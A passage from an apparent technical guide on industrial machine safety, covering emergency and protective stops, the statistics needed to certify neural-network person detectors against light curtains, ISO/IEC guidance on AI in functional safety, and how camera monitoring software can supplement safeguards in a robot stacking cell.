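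The alternative is for the robot to kneel or sit down before it loses power. This fits ISO's definition of a category 1 stop, and the standard mentions predetermined shutdown sequences. But the robot keeps moving until the sequence ends, and it needs working balance control throughout. If balance control has failed, the robot will fall anyway. Bystanders would then have to think about which way it might fall before pressing the button, which ISO 13850 is meant to spare them. Until there is a better solution, it is sensible to keep people at least the robot's height away from it, in addition to the separation distance for its movement.

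ISO's robotics committee has started work on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay stable, whether on legs or wheels. Until it is published, manufacturers have to show that these machines are safe through their own risk assessments. That is difficult. For example, researchers who put a legged robot behind a light curtain found that its stopping time varied with its stride.

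### Why a stop triggered by software is not an emergency stop

ISO defines an emergency stop device as one that a person operates by hand. The European Commission's paper therefore classes light curtains, pressure mats and laser scanners as protective devices that the machine must have in addition to its emergency stop. Camera software that stops the arm when it detects a person belongs in the same category, even if it uses the same contactors as the emergency stop, removes power at once and needs a manual reset.

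The automatic stop after a rope breaks responds to a failure of the emergency stop device rather than to a detected danger, so it is not an exception to the rule that a person operates the emergency stop. A stop icon on a touchscreen is unsuitable as an emergency stop even though a person operates it, because the screen may have frozen or be showing another page, and the icon does not latch.

The distinction affects several design decisions.

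| | Emergency stop | Protective stop |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | One deliberate action by a person | A safeguard, such as the light curtain |
| Separation distance | None, because nobody can guarantee a person's response time | Calculated from the overall system response time |
| Required reliability | At least level c | Set by the risk, level d in the stacking cell |
| Power after the stop | Removed | May stay on if the control system reliably keeps the machine still |
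| Before restarting | Find out why someone pressed it, then release it | Check that nobody is inside, then reset from outside |

Once people rely on the cameras for protection, the camera stop is a safety function. It needs reliability that matches the risk and a safeguard distance based on its response time. If a designer calls it an "emergency stop", it may appear to need only the minimum of performance level c and no safeguard distance.

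Connecting the cameras to the emergency stop circuit is also a bad idea in practice. Suppose the software stops the arm by mistake once an hour in a cell that runs day and night, and people press the red button four times a year for good reason. Someone would reset about 2,190 false stops for every real one. Few people would keep inspecting the cell each time, as the handbook requires. Frequent stops at full speed also wear out the brakes, and the curtain's separation distance depends on them.

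The owner cannot remove the emergency stop buttons just because cameras cover the whole cell. The software reacts only to what its makers designed it to detect, but a person may notice a danger nobody foresaw from a burning smell, a strange noise or a feeling that something is wrong. The buttons cannot replace the light curtain, though, because people react too slowly.

### The review of ISO 13850

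ISO reviews its standards every five years. It confirmed the 2015 edition in December 2020 and opened the next review on 15 October 2025. By June 2026, ISO's catalogue listed the standard at stage 90.60, which means that the review has closed, according to ISO's *stage codes*. The catalogue showed no decision to confirm the standard again (stage 90.93) or revise it (stage 90.92), and no project for a new edition, so the 2015 edition remained current.

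Europe adopted the 2015 text without changes, according to the foreword to ISO's British edition, so a revision would probably lead to a new European edition too. Wireless controls and balancing robots would be good reasons for the committee to revise it, since the current edition does not explain how to stop a machine that falls over when it loses power.

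## Whether machine learning can be trusted to detect people

An emergency stop depends on someone noticing the danger. The cameras above the stacking cell could stop the arm automatically, provided their software reliably detects people. Such software usually relies on a neural network, a program that learns from example images instead of following rules written by a programmer. A network that misses a few people may be good enough to count visitors, but before it can replace a light curtain, its maker has to show that its rate of missed detections is within the extremely low limits permitted.

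### What a certified sensor has to detect

IEC 61496 is a series of standards for devices that detect people without contact. Part 1 gives general requirements, other parts cover light curtains, laser scanners and camera devices, and a technical specification covers radar. For each kind of device, the series specifies a physical test object that a laboratory can use to check detection. For the stacking cell's curtain, this is an opaque rod 30 mm thick. A tester moves it slowly through the detection zone, and the curtain must signal a stop the whole time the rod is inside. Because the curtain responds only to blocked light, one that detects the rod will also detect a bare arm or a leg in a protective suit, so the tester doesn't need to try different postures or clothes.

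Laser scanners are harder to test because they measure the light that comes back from a person's leg, and dark cloth reflects very little, so the test has to include very dark objects. Devices that measure distance by comparing the pictures from two cameras are less reliable on surfaces that blend into the background, so contrast matters too. But only a few physical properties matter, and a tester can choose a worst case for each.

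The devices also check themselves. A light curtain regularly tests its beams and outputs, and signals a stop if it finds a fault. A power cut, a broken cable or a dirty lens has the same effect, because the arm may move only while light arriving at the receivers shows that the opening is clear.

A neural network that detects people has the opposite default. It reports nothing unless part of the picture resembles the people in its training images closely enough. An empty cell and a worker the network fails to recognise therefore produce the same output. A self-test can show that the camera works and that the processor calculates correctly, but not that the network would recognise someone in a raincoat crouching behind a pallet. There is no equivalent of the 30 mm rod, because nobody knows which combination of posture, clothing and lighting is the worst case.

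Cameras can work without recognising people. One kind of device in the IEC 61496 series checks for a known pattern, for example on the floor, and signals a stop when anything covers part of it. Newer certified sensors also work without recognition. SICK's safeVisionary2 measures distance by how long light takes to return, and is certified to performance level c, according to Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety*. Begg's *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor* (June 2026) describes a sensor that uses sound.

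All these devices stop the machine whether they detect a person or a cardboard box. When the driverless truck from the earlier example comes to the stacking cell for a full pallet, it interrupts the light curtain and the arm stops, although nobody is in danger. Machine learning is attractive here mainly because software that could tell the truck from a worker would let the arm keep running.

### How ISO and IEC classify AI in safety systems

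ISO and IEC published their first guidance on AI in functional safety in January 2024 as a technical report, TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The report explains methods and risks but sets no requirements, so a product cannot conform to it as it can to ISO 13849-1. It notes that mature safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. India has adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

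The report classifies AI in two ways. One is by usage level, which describes what the AI does in relation to a safety function. The table gives examples of these levels for the stacking cell.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example in the stacking cell |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make decisions automatically | A network stops the arm in place of the curtain |
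| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but makes no decisions, as in diagnostics | A network checks whether the arm stopped in time |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | An AI tool writes code for the safety controller |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that makes no automatic decisions | An AI tool writes code for the brake diagnostics |
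| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A network warns people away, so fewer of them break the beams |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated from it, so it has no effect | A network on a separate computer counts boxes |

The technology class describes how far existing safety methods apply to the AI. Existing standards cover everything needed to build and review class I technology. They cover only part of what is needed for class II, but developers can identify additional methods to fill the gap. No known methods are sufficient for class III.

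Existing standards are enough for class I at any usage level, and for any class at level D, where an AI failure can't affect the safety function. At the other levels, class II needs extra requirements, and the report identifies no adequate approach for class III.

One product can contain several classes. The code libraries that run a neural network can be class I, because engineers can review them like any other code, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III. Whether a person detector can perform a safety function at all depends on which of those two classes it falls into. The report does not classify person detectors, and a developer who claims class II has to show that the extra methods fill the gap.

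The V model from the section on control reliability is hard to apply to a neural network. The team can't check the network against its specification, because the training images take the place of a specification. The team also can't fix one fault at a time, because new training data changes the whole network. If the network misses crouching people and the team adds pictures of them, it may get worse at recognising people who carry boxes. The team then has to repeat every test, not only those for crouching. Conditions at the machine may also drift away from the training images over the years, for example when the owner replaces the lamps or buys new work clothes.

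Level D is the easy route. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) claim it in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* for a system on ships that take on hydrogen fuel. After a leak, their software forecasts where the gas will spread and estimates how certain the forecast is, so that operators can act early. A separate conventional system shuts everything down when the gas reaches a flammable concentration, regardless of the forecast.

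The separation is sound, but the classification looks too lenient. The forecast is meant to let operators avoid the emergency shutdown, and one of ISO and IEC's examples of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. An operator who trusts a reassuring forecast may also delay a step that would have prevented the shutdown. The cameras at the stacking cell would also belong to level C if they warn people away from the opening. Level D would fit only if nobody's behaviour near the arm depended on them.

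A successor with requirements, the multi-part technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, is being developed. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project page for the part with the requirements, says the specification is to be used with existing safety standards. BSI adds that the series gives details specific to machine learning and covers how security threats can affect safety. Committee voting on the part with examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026. Flehmig and colleagues still described the series as a committee draft in October 2026, so makers of person detectors have no finished specification to follow.

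### Why the proof takes 340 years

The stacking cell's stop needs performance level d, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. The most direct way to show that a detector meets this limit is to run it and count the people it misses.

If dangerous failures happen at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below λ, the failure-free run has to be so long that a detector with a rate of λ would have had only a 5 per cent chance of getting through it. That gives

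t = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For a rate of one failure in a million hours, the required time t is about 3 million hours, or some 340 years of continuous running. If the detector misses one person during that time, the required time rises to about 4.7 million hours.

The table gives the result for each level. The last column assumes that someone approaches the machine once a minute, as might happen beside a busy aisle.

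| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour, upper limit | Failure-free running needed | Highest miss rate at one approach a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁴ | 3.4 years | 1 in 600,000 |
| b | 10⁻⁵ | 34 years | 1 in 6 million |
| c | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 114 years | 1 in 20 million |
| d | 10⁻⁶ | 342 years | 1 in 60 million |
| e | 10⁻⁷ | 3,420 years | 1 in 600 million |

If people approach a machine 60 times an hour, they approach it 60 million times in a million hours, and a level d detector must miss fewer than one of those approaches. Testing this would take 180 million approaches without a miss, which is 57 years of volunteers walking up to the machine every ten seconds, day and night.

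The stacking cell has fewer entries, at 36 a day or 1.5 an hour, so the detector could miss one in 1.5 million if it had the whole failure allowance to itself. But in the earlier calculation, the controller, contactors and brakes used up 240 of the permitted 1,000 failures per billion hours. That leaves 760 for whatever replaces the curtain, or one missed entry in about 2 million, and lengthens the time needed to prove that rate to 450 years.

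A manufacturer can spread the hours across many cells and use each cell's light curtain to check the cameras. Suppose it installs cameras in 342 such cells without letting them control anything. Each time someone breaks a beam, the camera's log should show a person. After a year there would be 4.5 million entries to check, and if the cameras had missed none of them, the manufacturer would have the 3 million hours it needs.

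A large manufacturer could afford this, but the result would be weaker than it looks. Every cell would have to run the same version of the software throughout, and retraining the network would restart the count. Most of the entries would come from the same few hundred workers in the same clothes, so they would cover far fewer situations than their number suggests. The conclusion would also hold only for places that resemble the 342 cells. ISO and IEC likewise say that statistical evaluation in general assumes the test data are similar enough to real use.

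IEC 61508, the general standard on functional safety, also grades safety functions by failures per use, as *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) explains. That scale is for functions that people need no more than once a year, such as some emergency shutdowns, so it doesn't apply to the stacking cell, which someone enters every 40 minutes. On this easier scale, the equivalent of level d allows up to one failure in 100 uses, so about 300 flawless trials would be enough.

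### Whether a hardware rate is the right measure

Makers of light curtains calculate a failure rate rather than running the curtains for 3 million hours, or about 340 years. That rate covers only random hardware faults. When a neural network misses a person, no component has failed, and the same picture would give the same result again, so the miss is a systematic fault. It seems unfair to require 3 million failure-free hours for a network when no other safety software has to meet that requirement.

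The objection is right about where the rate comes from, but ISO 13849-1 can leave software errors out of the calculation only because the V model limits them. A neural network has no specification for the V model to start from, so we have to rely much more on measurement. In TR 5469, ISO and IEC similarly recommend deriving an acceptable failure rate from the goals for the whole system when a developer can't prove that the core function is correct. For software that detects people, the size of the test database should follow from the target failure rate and the required confidence.

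Leaving out missed detections would also make the performance level meaningless for the person it is supposed to protect. A network that missed one entry in 10,000 would miss more than one a year in the stacking cell, whereas the two contactors fail to stop the arm about once in 4,600 years. A certificate that covered only hardware faults would therefore leave out most of the risk.

The objection does show that a low average failure rate is not enough. Random faults affect everyone who uses the machine equally, but a network's errors are concentrated on people whose appearance was rare in its training data. A detector could meet the average for level d and still miss every wheelchair user, if wheelchair users rarely came near the machine. A developer therefore has to test detection of such groups separately.

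### What recent experiments found

The most informative recent test comes from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich. In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026) describe a laboratory robot arm with three ceiling cameras that record colour and distance. The arm is supposed to stop for people and keep running for driverless vehicles, which is what the owner of the stacking cell would like.

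The researchers collected pictures of situations that usually defeat such software. In 2,520 frames containing 7,532 marked people, the network missed 1,897, or 25 per cent. This is not an estimate of how many people it would miss on a normal day, because the test set is deliberately hard. It is more useful as a list of weaknesses, which the researchers sort into three groups:

- Something hides part of the person, such as a box they are carrying.
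- The person is in an unusual posture, for example bending down to tie a shoe, while most training pictures show people standing or walking.
- The person looks unusual, for example in a fire protection suit.

Workers in a stacking cell routinely carry boxes and crouch beside pallets, so two of the three weaknesses arise in normal work.

Kurzidem and colleagues aim for performance level b, which requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour. They propose combining several frames, so that the system misses a person only if the network fails in all of them. If the chance of a miss is 0.2518 in each frame and the errors are independent, the chance of missing someone in nine frames running is 0.2518⁹, or about 4 in a million, which is below 10⁻⁵. They point out that this holds only without systematic errors, and the weaknesses they list show that there are some.

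The calculation also compares two different quantities, a 4-in-a-million chance of missing one person during nine frames and a limit on failures per hour. With one approach a minute, the system would miss someone about every 4,100 hours. That rate is about 24 times the limit for level b and also exceeds the limit for level a.

If misses in different frames were independent, combining 12 frames would be enough for level b and 13 for level d, even with a detector that misses a quarter of people. Misses are unlikely to be independent, though, because frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical and someone tying a shoe stays down for several seconds. If just one approach in 1,000 is by a person whom the network can't recognise in any frame, the system misses someone every 17 hours at a busy machine, however many frames it combines.

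Using more frames also increases the separation distance. At 30 frames a second, nine frames take 0.3 seconds, which adds the 480 mm a person walks in that time. If a detection in any single frame stops the arm, a network that wrongly detects a person in one frame out of 10,000 would stop it about 11 times an hour. Requiring two detections in nine frames would prevent most of these stops, but it would raise the chance of missing someone from about 1 in 245,000 to 1 in 8,800, even if errors in different frames were independent.

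Even if the network had found all 7,532 people in the test set, this would also have shown only that it misses fewer than about one in 2,500. Better networks will miss fewer people than this one, which comes from a first round of development with common detection methods. They would still need the same 3 million hours of testing, because the length of the proof depends on the target, but they would be more likely to pass.

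A Swedish experiment achieved a much better figure on an easier task. Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson (2026) trained a network to recognise the faces of authorised people at a gate in front of a rotating machine, and their best versions identified about 97 per cent of the test images correctly. They describe the work in *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product*, their bachelor thesis at Chalmers University of Technology with the research institute RISE.

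The 1,800 images showed mostly three people, and the test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the network had to recognise familiar faces in a familiar room. Both students say the figures may therefore be too optimistic. Cropping the images to the face or removing colour made little difference separately, but doing both reduced accuracy to 86 per cent.

The dangerous error is letting a stranger in. Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson wanted this to happen in at most 1 per cent of cases. Demonstrating that takes about 300 test images of strangers without an error. The class for unknown cases had 300 images, of which roughly 30 were in the test set, and 30 correct answers show only that the error rate is below about 10 per cent. The class also consisted of backgrounds, objects and noise, and a stranger's face probably has more in common with the three faces the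 network knows than with any of these.

The gate has a safer default than a person detector, though. It stays locked unless the network is at least 95 per cent confident that it recognises someone authorised, so failing to recognise a person is safe. A light curtain also needs positive evidence before it allows anything dangerous. This approach can't be transferred directly to the stacking cell, because the network there would have to be confident that nobody is present. A confidence figure is also only as reliable as its calibration, and ISO and IEC warn that networks often give wrong answers with high confidence, particularly for inputs unlike their training data.

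### Pairing a learned detector with a simpler one

Proving that a neural network is reliable enough is difficult, so many designs add a simpler system alongside it. TR 5469 describes designs in which a monitor switches to a conventional back-up when the network seems to be failing, a conventional supervisor restricts the network to safe actions, or several networks vote on the output.

Voting is the weakest of these for detecting people. Suppose two networks each miss one person in 1,000. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same person once in a million approaches. If they share 5 per cent of their errors, it happens once in 20,000. Networks trained on similar pictures are likely to share far more, since neither has seen many people in fire suits. ISO and IEC recommend that the networks differ in their training data, labelling rules, teams and sensors. The two contactors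 had a similar problem, since common causes made up most of their remaining risk, but the standard's checklist for contactors has no equivalent for networks.

To detect when the network may be unreliable, a monitor can compare each image with the training data and stop the arm if the image is too different. This prevents some dangerous errors but causes some unnecessary stops. The monitor may not stop the arm for a worker whose posture makes her look like part of the pallet, because the image as a whole may still resemble the training data.

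Kurzidem and colleagues pair their network with conventional motion detection, which responds to any change in the picture and doesn't depend on recognising a person. It would detect someone in a fire suit or someone bending down, at least while they were moving. It might miss a worker who stood still for long enough, for example to read a label behind the pallet.

The larger problem is that vehicles move too. If motion alone can stop the arm, the arm stops for every passing truck, and there is no benefit to adding the network. If the network can override the motion detector when the network recognises a truck, a network error can keep the arm running while someone walks beside that truck.

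The same choice comes up with any certified sensor. If the network in the stacking cell can only add to the curtain's stops, a miss leaves the worker no worse off than with the curtain alone, and nobody has to prove a miss rate. If it can make the controller ignore the curtain when the truck comes through, output rises, but the network performs a safety function at level d and needs the full proof. Most of the economic benefit of recognising people, and all of the danger, comes from letting the network override the curtain.

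Trucks and pallets can often pass through a light curtain without a system that recognises people. Conventional cells use muting, which briefly suspends the curtain when sensors at fixed positions detect an object of the expected length moving at the expected speed. A designer can test this with a pallet. Muting needs a regular object on a fixed path, so it would not help a robot arm in an open hall where vehicles and people cross from all sides. Fraunhofer chose that setting, where a learned detector has the most to offer.

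Fraunhofer IKS aims to do more than add to existing safeguards. Its page *PROTECT*, on a joint project with a second Fraunhofer institute, describes a prototype meant to surpass light barriers. The prototype may well be more flexible than they are, but the 25 per cent figure from the institute's own hard test set shows that much work remains on reliability.

### Learned detectors with a certificate

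At least one learned detector has a functional safety certificate. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (April 2025) announced that the company's camera sensor had reached SIL 1 under EN 61508, and called it the first of its kind in the world. The sensor stops the machine when it detects a person in a critical zone.

This is progress, since no such product existed a few years ago. SIL 1 corresponds to performance levels b and c, so the camera could not replace the curtain in the stacking cell. According to the table above, demonstrating the upper limit of SIL 1 takes 34 years of failure-free running, or one year with 34 cameras. A small company could manage that, which may be why the first certificate is at the lowest level.

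A buyer should ask what the certificate covers, because an assessor can reach SIL 1 for such a camera's electronics, self-tests and ordinary software by established methods without settling how often the network misses someone. The buyer needs the permitted miss rate and the conditions under which it applies, such as range, lighting, camera angle and whether people may crouch or wear protective suits. If the conditions exclude crouching, they do not cover a cell where people lift boxes off pallets. An owner could narrow the conditions further, for instance by requiring everyone to wear a vest with a printed pattern that the camera is known to detect. That would bring back something like a test object, but under ISO 12100 the designer should still consider a visitor who comes in without a vest.

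LUIS Technology, a German maker of vehicle cameras, sells a deep-learning camera that detects people and issues warnings. According to the company's *LUIS EDGE AI® CAMERA*, it has a different kind of certificate, under the German test specification GS-Bau-70. The company's *The world's first safe AI camera* describes another model's communication with the vehicle as functionally safe. Safe communication helps ensure that a warning reaches the driver, but only if the network has produced one. Warning a driver is also less demanding than stopping a machine, because the driver is still expected to look.

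SICK offers both kinds of device. Its safeVisionary2, certified to level c, measures distances without identifying objects. Its Visionary AI-Assist combines a stereo camera with a network that recognises people, and Vollmuth's *Prevent Accidents With AI-Supported Sensor Solution* describes it as a product for collision protection and monitoring outdoors. Drivers soon ignore warnings if they get one for every bush and kerb, so distinguishing people from other things is very useful there, even if the network occasionally misses someone. Beside the stacking arm, a missed person could die, so the curtain stops the machine when anything breaks a beam.

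## How monitoring software can work alongside safeguards

A neural network can't replace the stacking cell's light curtain until someone has shown how rarely it misses people. The cameras can still be useful for monitoring, because the curtain, contactors and brakes protect the worker whatever the software reports. The table shows four roles the software could have.

| Role | What goes in | What comes out | If the software misses something | If it raises a false alarm |
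|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording near misses | Camera images and rules about where people may go | A log of events with video | The log understates the risk | Someone reviews a harmless event |
| Warning people | Camera images and marked zones | A light, a sound or a message | Nobody gets a warning, but the curtain still stops the arm | People learn to ignore warnings |
| Asking the ordinary controller to slow or stop the arm | Camera images and the arm's position | A request, handled like any production command | The arm runs until the curtain stops it | The cell loses output |
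| Noticing that someone has defeated a safeguard | Camera images and the signals from the curtain and gate switches | An alert, or a request to stop | The safeguard stays out of action | Someone checks a safeguard that works |

If someone has bypassed the light curtain, a worker the software misses is unprotected, as she would have been without the software.

### Adding a stop without overriding one

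In all four roles, the software may add a stop, but it may not delay, block or reset a safety function, and the designer may not count on it in the risk assessment.

German test bodies have a similar rule for assistance systems, which help people operate a machine or counteract their mistakes. According to Beckers (2025), in *Einsatz von KI im Maschinenschutz*, assistance functions formally contribute nothing to the required risk reduction, so firms may use them only in addition to existing safety functions or safeguards. They must also not create new hazards. The underlying test principles are set out in DGUV Test's *Principles for the testing and certification of safety-related assistance systems* (February 2026 version). They apply to assistance systems in general and, as Beckers points out, were not written specifically for AI.

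Well-intended monitoring software can easily break the rule. If it checks whether a worker or a pallet truck has broken the beams before passing on the stop signal, even a 0.1-second delay lets the worker get 160 mm closer to the moving arm, making the 848 mm separation distance too short. If the software ignores the curtain whenever it recognises a truck, one recognition error leaves the opening unguarded. If it resets the cell when the cameras show nobody inside, the arm can start while someone is crouching behind the pallet.

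Wiring is the most dependable way to enforce the rule. The software receives a copy of the curtain's signal and is wired to one input on the ordinary controller, but it has no connection that lets it change anything in the safety controller. The arm moves only if the ordinary controller commands a movement and the safety controller permits it. The software can therefore prevent a movement by holding back the command, but it can't make the arm move when the safety controller forbids it.

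Under this rule, the designer has to count any risk the software adds but gets no credit for any risk it removes. Taking credit would mean assuming how often the software detects people, and that assumption would need the proof described in the previous section. The rule seems unfair when the software is good, and it makes such software harder to sell, because an owner who buys it gets no floor space or extra speed in return.

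To check whether a design follows the rule, the designer can ask whether the cell would still meet its risk assessment without the monitoring software. If it would not, the software is performing a safety function.

### Whether a learned function adds hazards or raises risk

Software that passes this test can still make a machine more dangerous while it is running. ISO/TR 22100-5, a 2021 technical report on applying the ISO 12100 risk assessment to machine learning, covers this. For each learned function, the designer asks whether it introduces hazards or increases risks that the measures for the same machine without AI do not address. If not, no further measures are necessary.

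In one of the report's examples, which is similar to the stacking cell, a packaging robot learns to arrange pieces of different sizes on a pallet so that the load stays within a set size or weight. ISO sees no effect on safety, because the process stays within predetermined limits. In two other examples, a learned function controls the nozzles of a weed sprayer, and another works out how to remove cut parts from a laser cutting machine. The sprayer's operator sits in a protective cab, and guards keep people away from the cutting table, so the protection works whatever the software does.

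Some driverless trucks learn their own routes and speeds and drive where no fence separates them from people. ISO lists the additional risks as higher speed, stronger acceleration, sudden changes of direction and travel through places without enough clearance. Brake wear also becomes harder to predict. These trucks need sensors instead of guards, to detect people and adjust the truck's speed or route, with a detection field that changes with its speed.

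The answer to the same question differs for each use of learning in the stacking cell. If the arm learns a better stacking pattern but the controller still limits its path and speed, the risk stays the same. If the arm could also learn a shorter path that swings boxes past the opening, a box that came loose could fly into the aisle. A log adds no mechanical hazard because it moves nothing, but a siren might add one if it makes a worker jump back into the path of the pallet truck.

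ISO concludes in a report that the ISO 12100 method can completely address the risks of AI if the manufacturer has specified the limits within which the AI works. The report excludes AI that acts beyond those limits and AI in safety-related sensors and control systems, so a designer can't use it to justify replacing the light curtain with a neural network.

A designer who compares the machine with the same machine without AI can also easily overlook changes in how people behave, such as pressing reset after a glance at the camera screen. The designer should therefore ask the same question about the people around the machine.

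### Recording near misses

A near miss is an event that could have hurt someone but did not. *Event recognition for improved safety management*, a case study by the European Agency for Safety and Health at Work (EU-OSHA), describes an Irish company's software that records such events. The software connects to a site's existing security cameras, and the owner sets rules, such as which areas people may not enter. It logs every breach for safety staff to review. On average, it starts detecting events four to five weeks after the owner switches it on.

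One customer, a shipping company, learned from the log that the large cranes in its port terminals posed a significant risk, and ran safety campaigns about them. A British retailer changed its induction training. EU-OSHA collected little information from companies that use the systems in its developer case studies, so these examples show how companies used the log, but not whether fewer people got hurt.

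The most useful thing to record at the stacking cell would be how fast people approach. There is little evidence for the assumed speed of 1600 mm/s, and with 3000 entries a year the owner would soon know how many were faster than that and at what times of day. If most of the fast entries followed a conveyor jam, the owner could fix the conveyor.

The log could also show the brakes wearing out. In the earlier example, the arm's stopping time grew from 0.36 to 0.48 seconds, an increase of between three and four frames for a camera that takes 30 pictures a second. If the log showed an increase like this, a technician could measure the stopping time ahead of schedule. The scheduled measurements still have to take place, or the camera would become part of the safety system.

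A log is misleading if it consistently misses the same kind of event. If the network rarely recognises people who crouch, the log will show almost nobody crouching in the cell. The owner should therefore act at once on a log that shows more risk than the assessment assumed, but check a log that shows less. One check is to compare the number of people in the log with the number of times the curtain was interrupted.

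Bajrami and colleagues, who used camera data to choose the size of protective fields, suggest that their method would work best at the planning stage, before anyone has accepted the safety concept. This would avoid a new risk assessment later. But the data don't exist until a cell is running, so a planner would have to borrow data from another cell. Those data may not fit, because Bajrami and colleagues found that traffic differs noticeably between similar cells.

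EU-OSHA warns that safety officers may concentrate on the risks the software highlights and neglect other risks. The software's log can't replace walking round the cell and talking to the people who work there.

### Warning people

A warning has to arrive early enough for someone to act on it. Suppose the software takes half a second to detect a worker walking towards the arm, and she takes another half second to notice a flashing light. She walks 1.6 metres in that time. If the warning zone starts at the opening, she will break the beams before she notices the light. The zone therefore has to start well out in the aisle, where it also detects people who are just walking past.

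The best account of how such warnings work in practice is *Prevention of Collisions Between Mobile Machinery and Pedestrian Workers* (Gauthier, Burlet-Vienney and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with seven Canadian suppliers of systems that warn drivers on construction sites. All seven said that customers asked for changes after installation mainly because there were too many alarms in the cab. The suppliers of AI cameras reported that their systems gave false alarms for traffic cones and fire hydrants and might miss people lying on the ground. These admissions are notable because suppliers have a reason to play down faults.

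Camera lenses also need frequent cleaning, and fog and darkness reduce detection. Some cameras take up to 30 seconds to start, so a driver can reverse before detection is working. A pallet truck with such a camera should show the driver when detection is not yet working, because the driver otherwise can't tell a system that is still starting from one that has detected nobody.

Buyers can't easily compare detection systems. Gauthier and colleagues found that specifications on detection limits and training were often missing or inconsistent. In the French technical note *Prévention des collisions engins — piétons*, Tihay, Lamy and colleagues call for a precise account of when such systems fail to detect someone, how reliable they are, how to test them and which risks they do not cover.

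Vision-language models, a newer kind of software that can describe a picture in words, are not necessarily better at judging whether a worker is dangerously close to a machine. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) tested two of them on 355 pairs of pictures of a worker and an excavator. In each pair, one picture showed the worker close to the machine and the other showed him outside its operating zone. Qwen2.5-VL recognised 84.5 per cent of the dangerous pictures but also called 74 per cent of the safe ones hazardous. InternVL3.5 called every picture hazardous.

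The distance between the worker and the excavator barely affected the false alarms, so both models seem to have treated having the two in the same picture as a hazard. If one picture in 100 showed real danger, only about one in 88 of Qwen's alarms would be genuine. Both models date from 2025, and later ones may do better, but anyone who wants to use such a model beside a robot should test it on safe pictures as well as dangerous ones.

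People who get many false alarms stop reacting, while those who rarely get one may start to assume that no alarm means the way is clear. An article on trust in automation in DGUV Forum (2026), the magazine of the German accident insurers, describes both problems. It reports that a single unexpected standstill can noticeably reduce workers' trust and make them check the system much more. It also cites a study that found a 12 per cent higher accident risk with cruise control in cars, which fits the idea that people take more risks when a system helps them. Robot cells differ from cars, but an owner should expect similar habits.

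The article recommends giving people clear feedback about what the system is doing and what its limits are, so that they trust it about as much as it deserves. The stacking cell could have a screen showing the monitored area and a sign saying that the cameras do not make the cell safe to enter.

### Slowing or stopping the arm early

A request to slow or stop is the role in which the software comes closest to acting like a safeguard, and the processing delay shows why it is not one. If the owner relied on the cameras instead of the curtain, their delay would become part of the overall system response time. At a walking speed of 1600 mm/s, half a second of processing adds

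0.5 × 1600 = 800 mm

to the cell's 848 mm, for a total of 1648 mm. Even this is too short, because it uses the curtain's reaching distance. With the 3D camera device from the earlier example that detects objects of 55 mm, the distance would rise from 1213 to 2013 mm.

As long as the curtain is the safeguard, it can stay at 848 mm, and the software's delay only determines how far out the software has to detect people. The software needs 0.5 seconds, and the electronics and brakes need another 0.40 seconds. If the software detects a worker at least 0.9 s × 1600 mm/s = 1440 mm in front of the curtain, the arm will have stopped by the time she breaks the beams. If it detects her later, the curtain stops the arm as before.

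Monitoring software helps most in cases that ISO 13855 leaves out, such as a worker jogging toward the arm. At 2500 mm/s, she reaches the arm 0.29 seconds after the light curtain reacts, but the arm takes 0.40 seconds to stop from 2 m/s. If the software has already slowed the arm to 1 m/s, its braking time halves and it stops in about 0.22 seconds, before she reaches it. To slow the arm in time, the software has to detect her about 1.8 metres in front of the curtain. The designer can't count on this slowdown in the risk assessment, but it still makes the worker safer.

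The drawback is nuisance stops, meaning stops for people who are in no danger. If 300 people a shift walk past within 1440 mm of the opening and each stop delays the cell by four seconds, the cell loses 20 minutes, or about 4 per cent of an eight-hour shift. Slowing the arm instead of stopping it loses less time and keeps most of the benefit.

The software could also try to tell who is heading for the cell, as Bajrami and colleagues did in their recordings. If a monitoring layer labelled someone wrongly, the light curtain would still stop the arm as it does today, a little later than the software would have.

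The request should cause an ordinary controlled stop that keeps the gripper's vacuum on, not an emergency stop, which only a person should trigger. When the aisle is clear, the software may cancel its own request and the arm may continue, but only if the curtain's stop is not active. If the connection to the cameras fails, the controller could keep the arm at low speed and switch on a lamp. The risk assessment would also allow full speed, but people who are used to the arm slowing down for them need to know that it no longer does.

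*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* shows how quickly this role can turn into a safety function. On the unfenced Korean production line described earlier, a neural network located obstacles from 3D laser measurements, slowed the robot when something entered an outer zone and triggered a protective stop when something entered an inner one. The robot ran for just over five hours, and an operator came to load or remove parts about every 12 to 15 minutes, making 20 to 26 visits. Even if the network detected the operator every time, we could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it misses fewer than about one visit in nine. The run is good evidence that the robot can make motors between visits, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the network could protect people.

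### How often people defeat safeguards, and why

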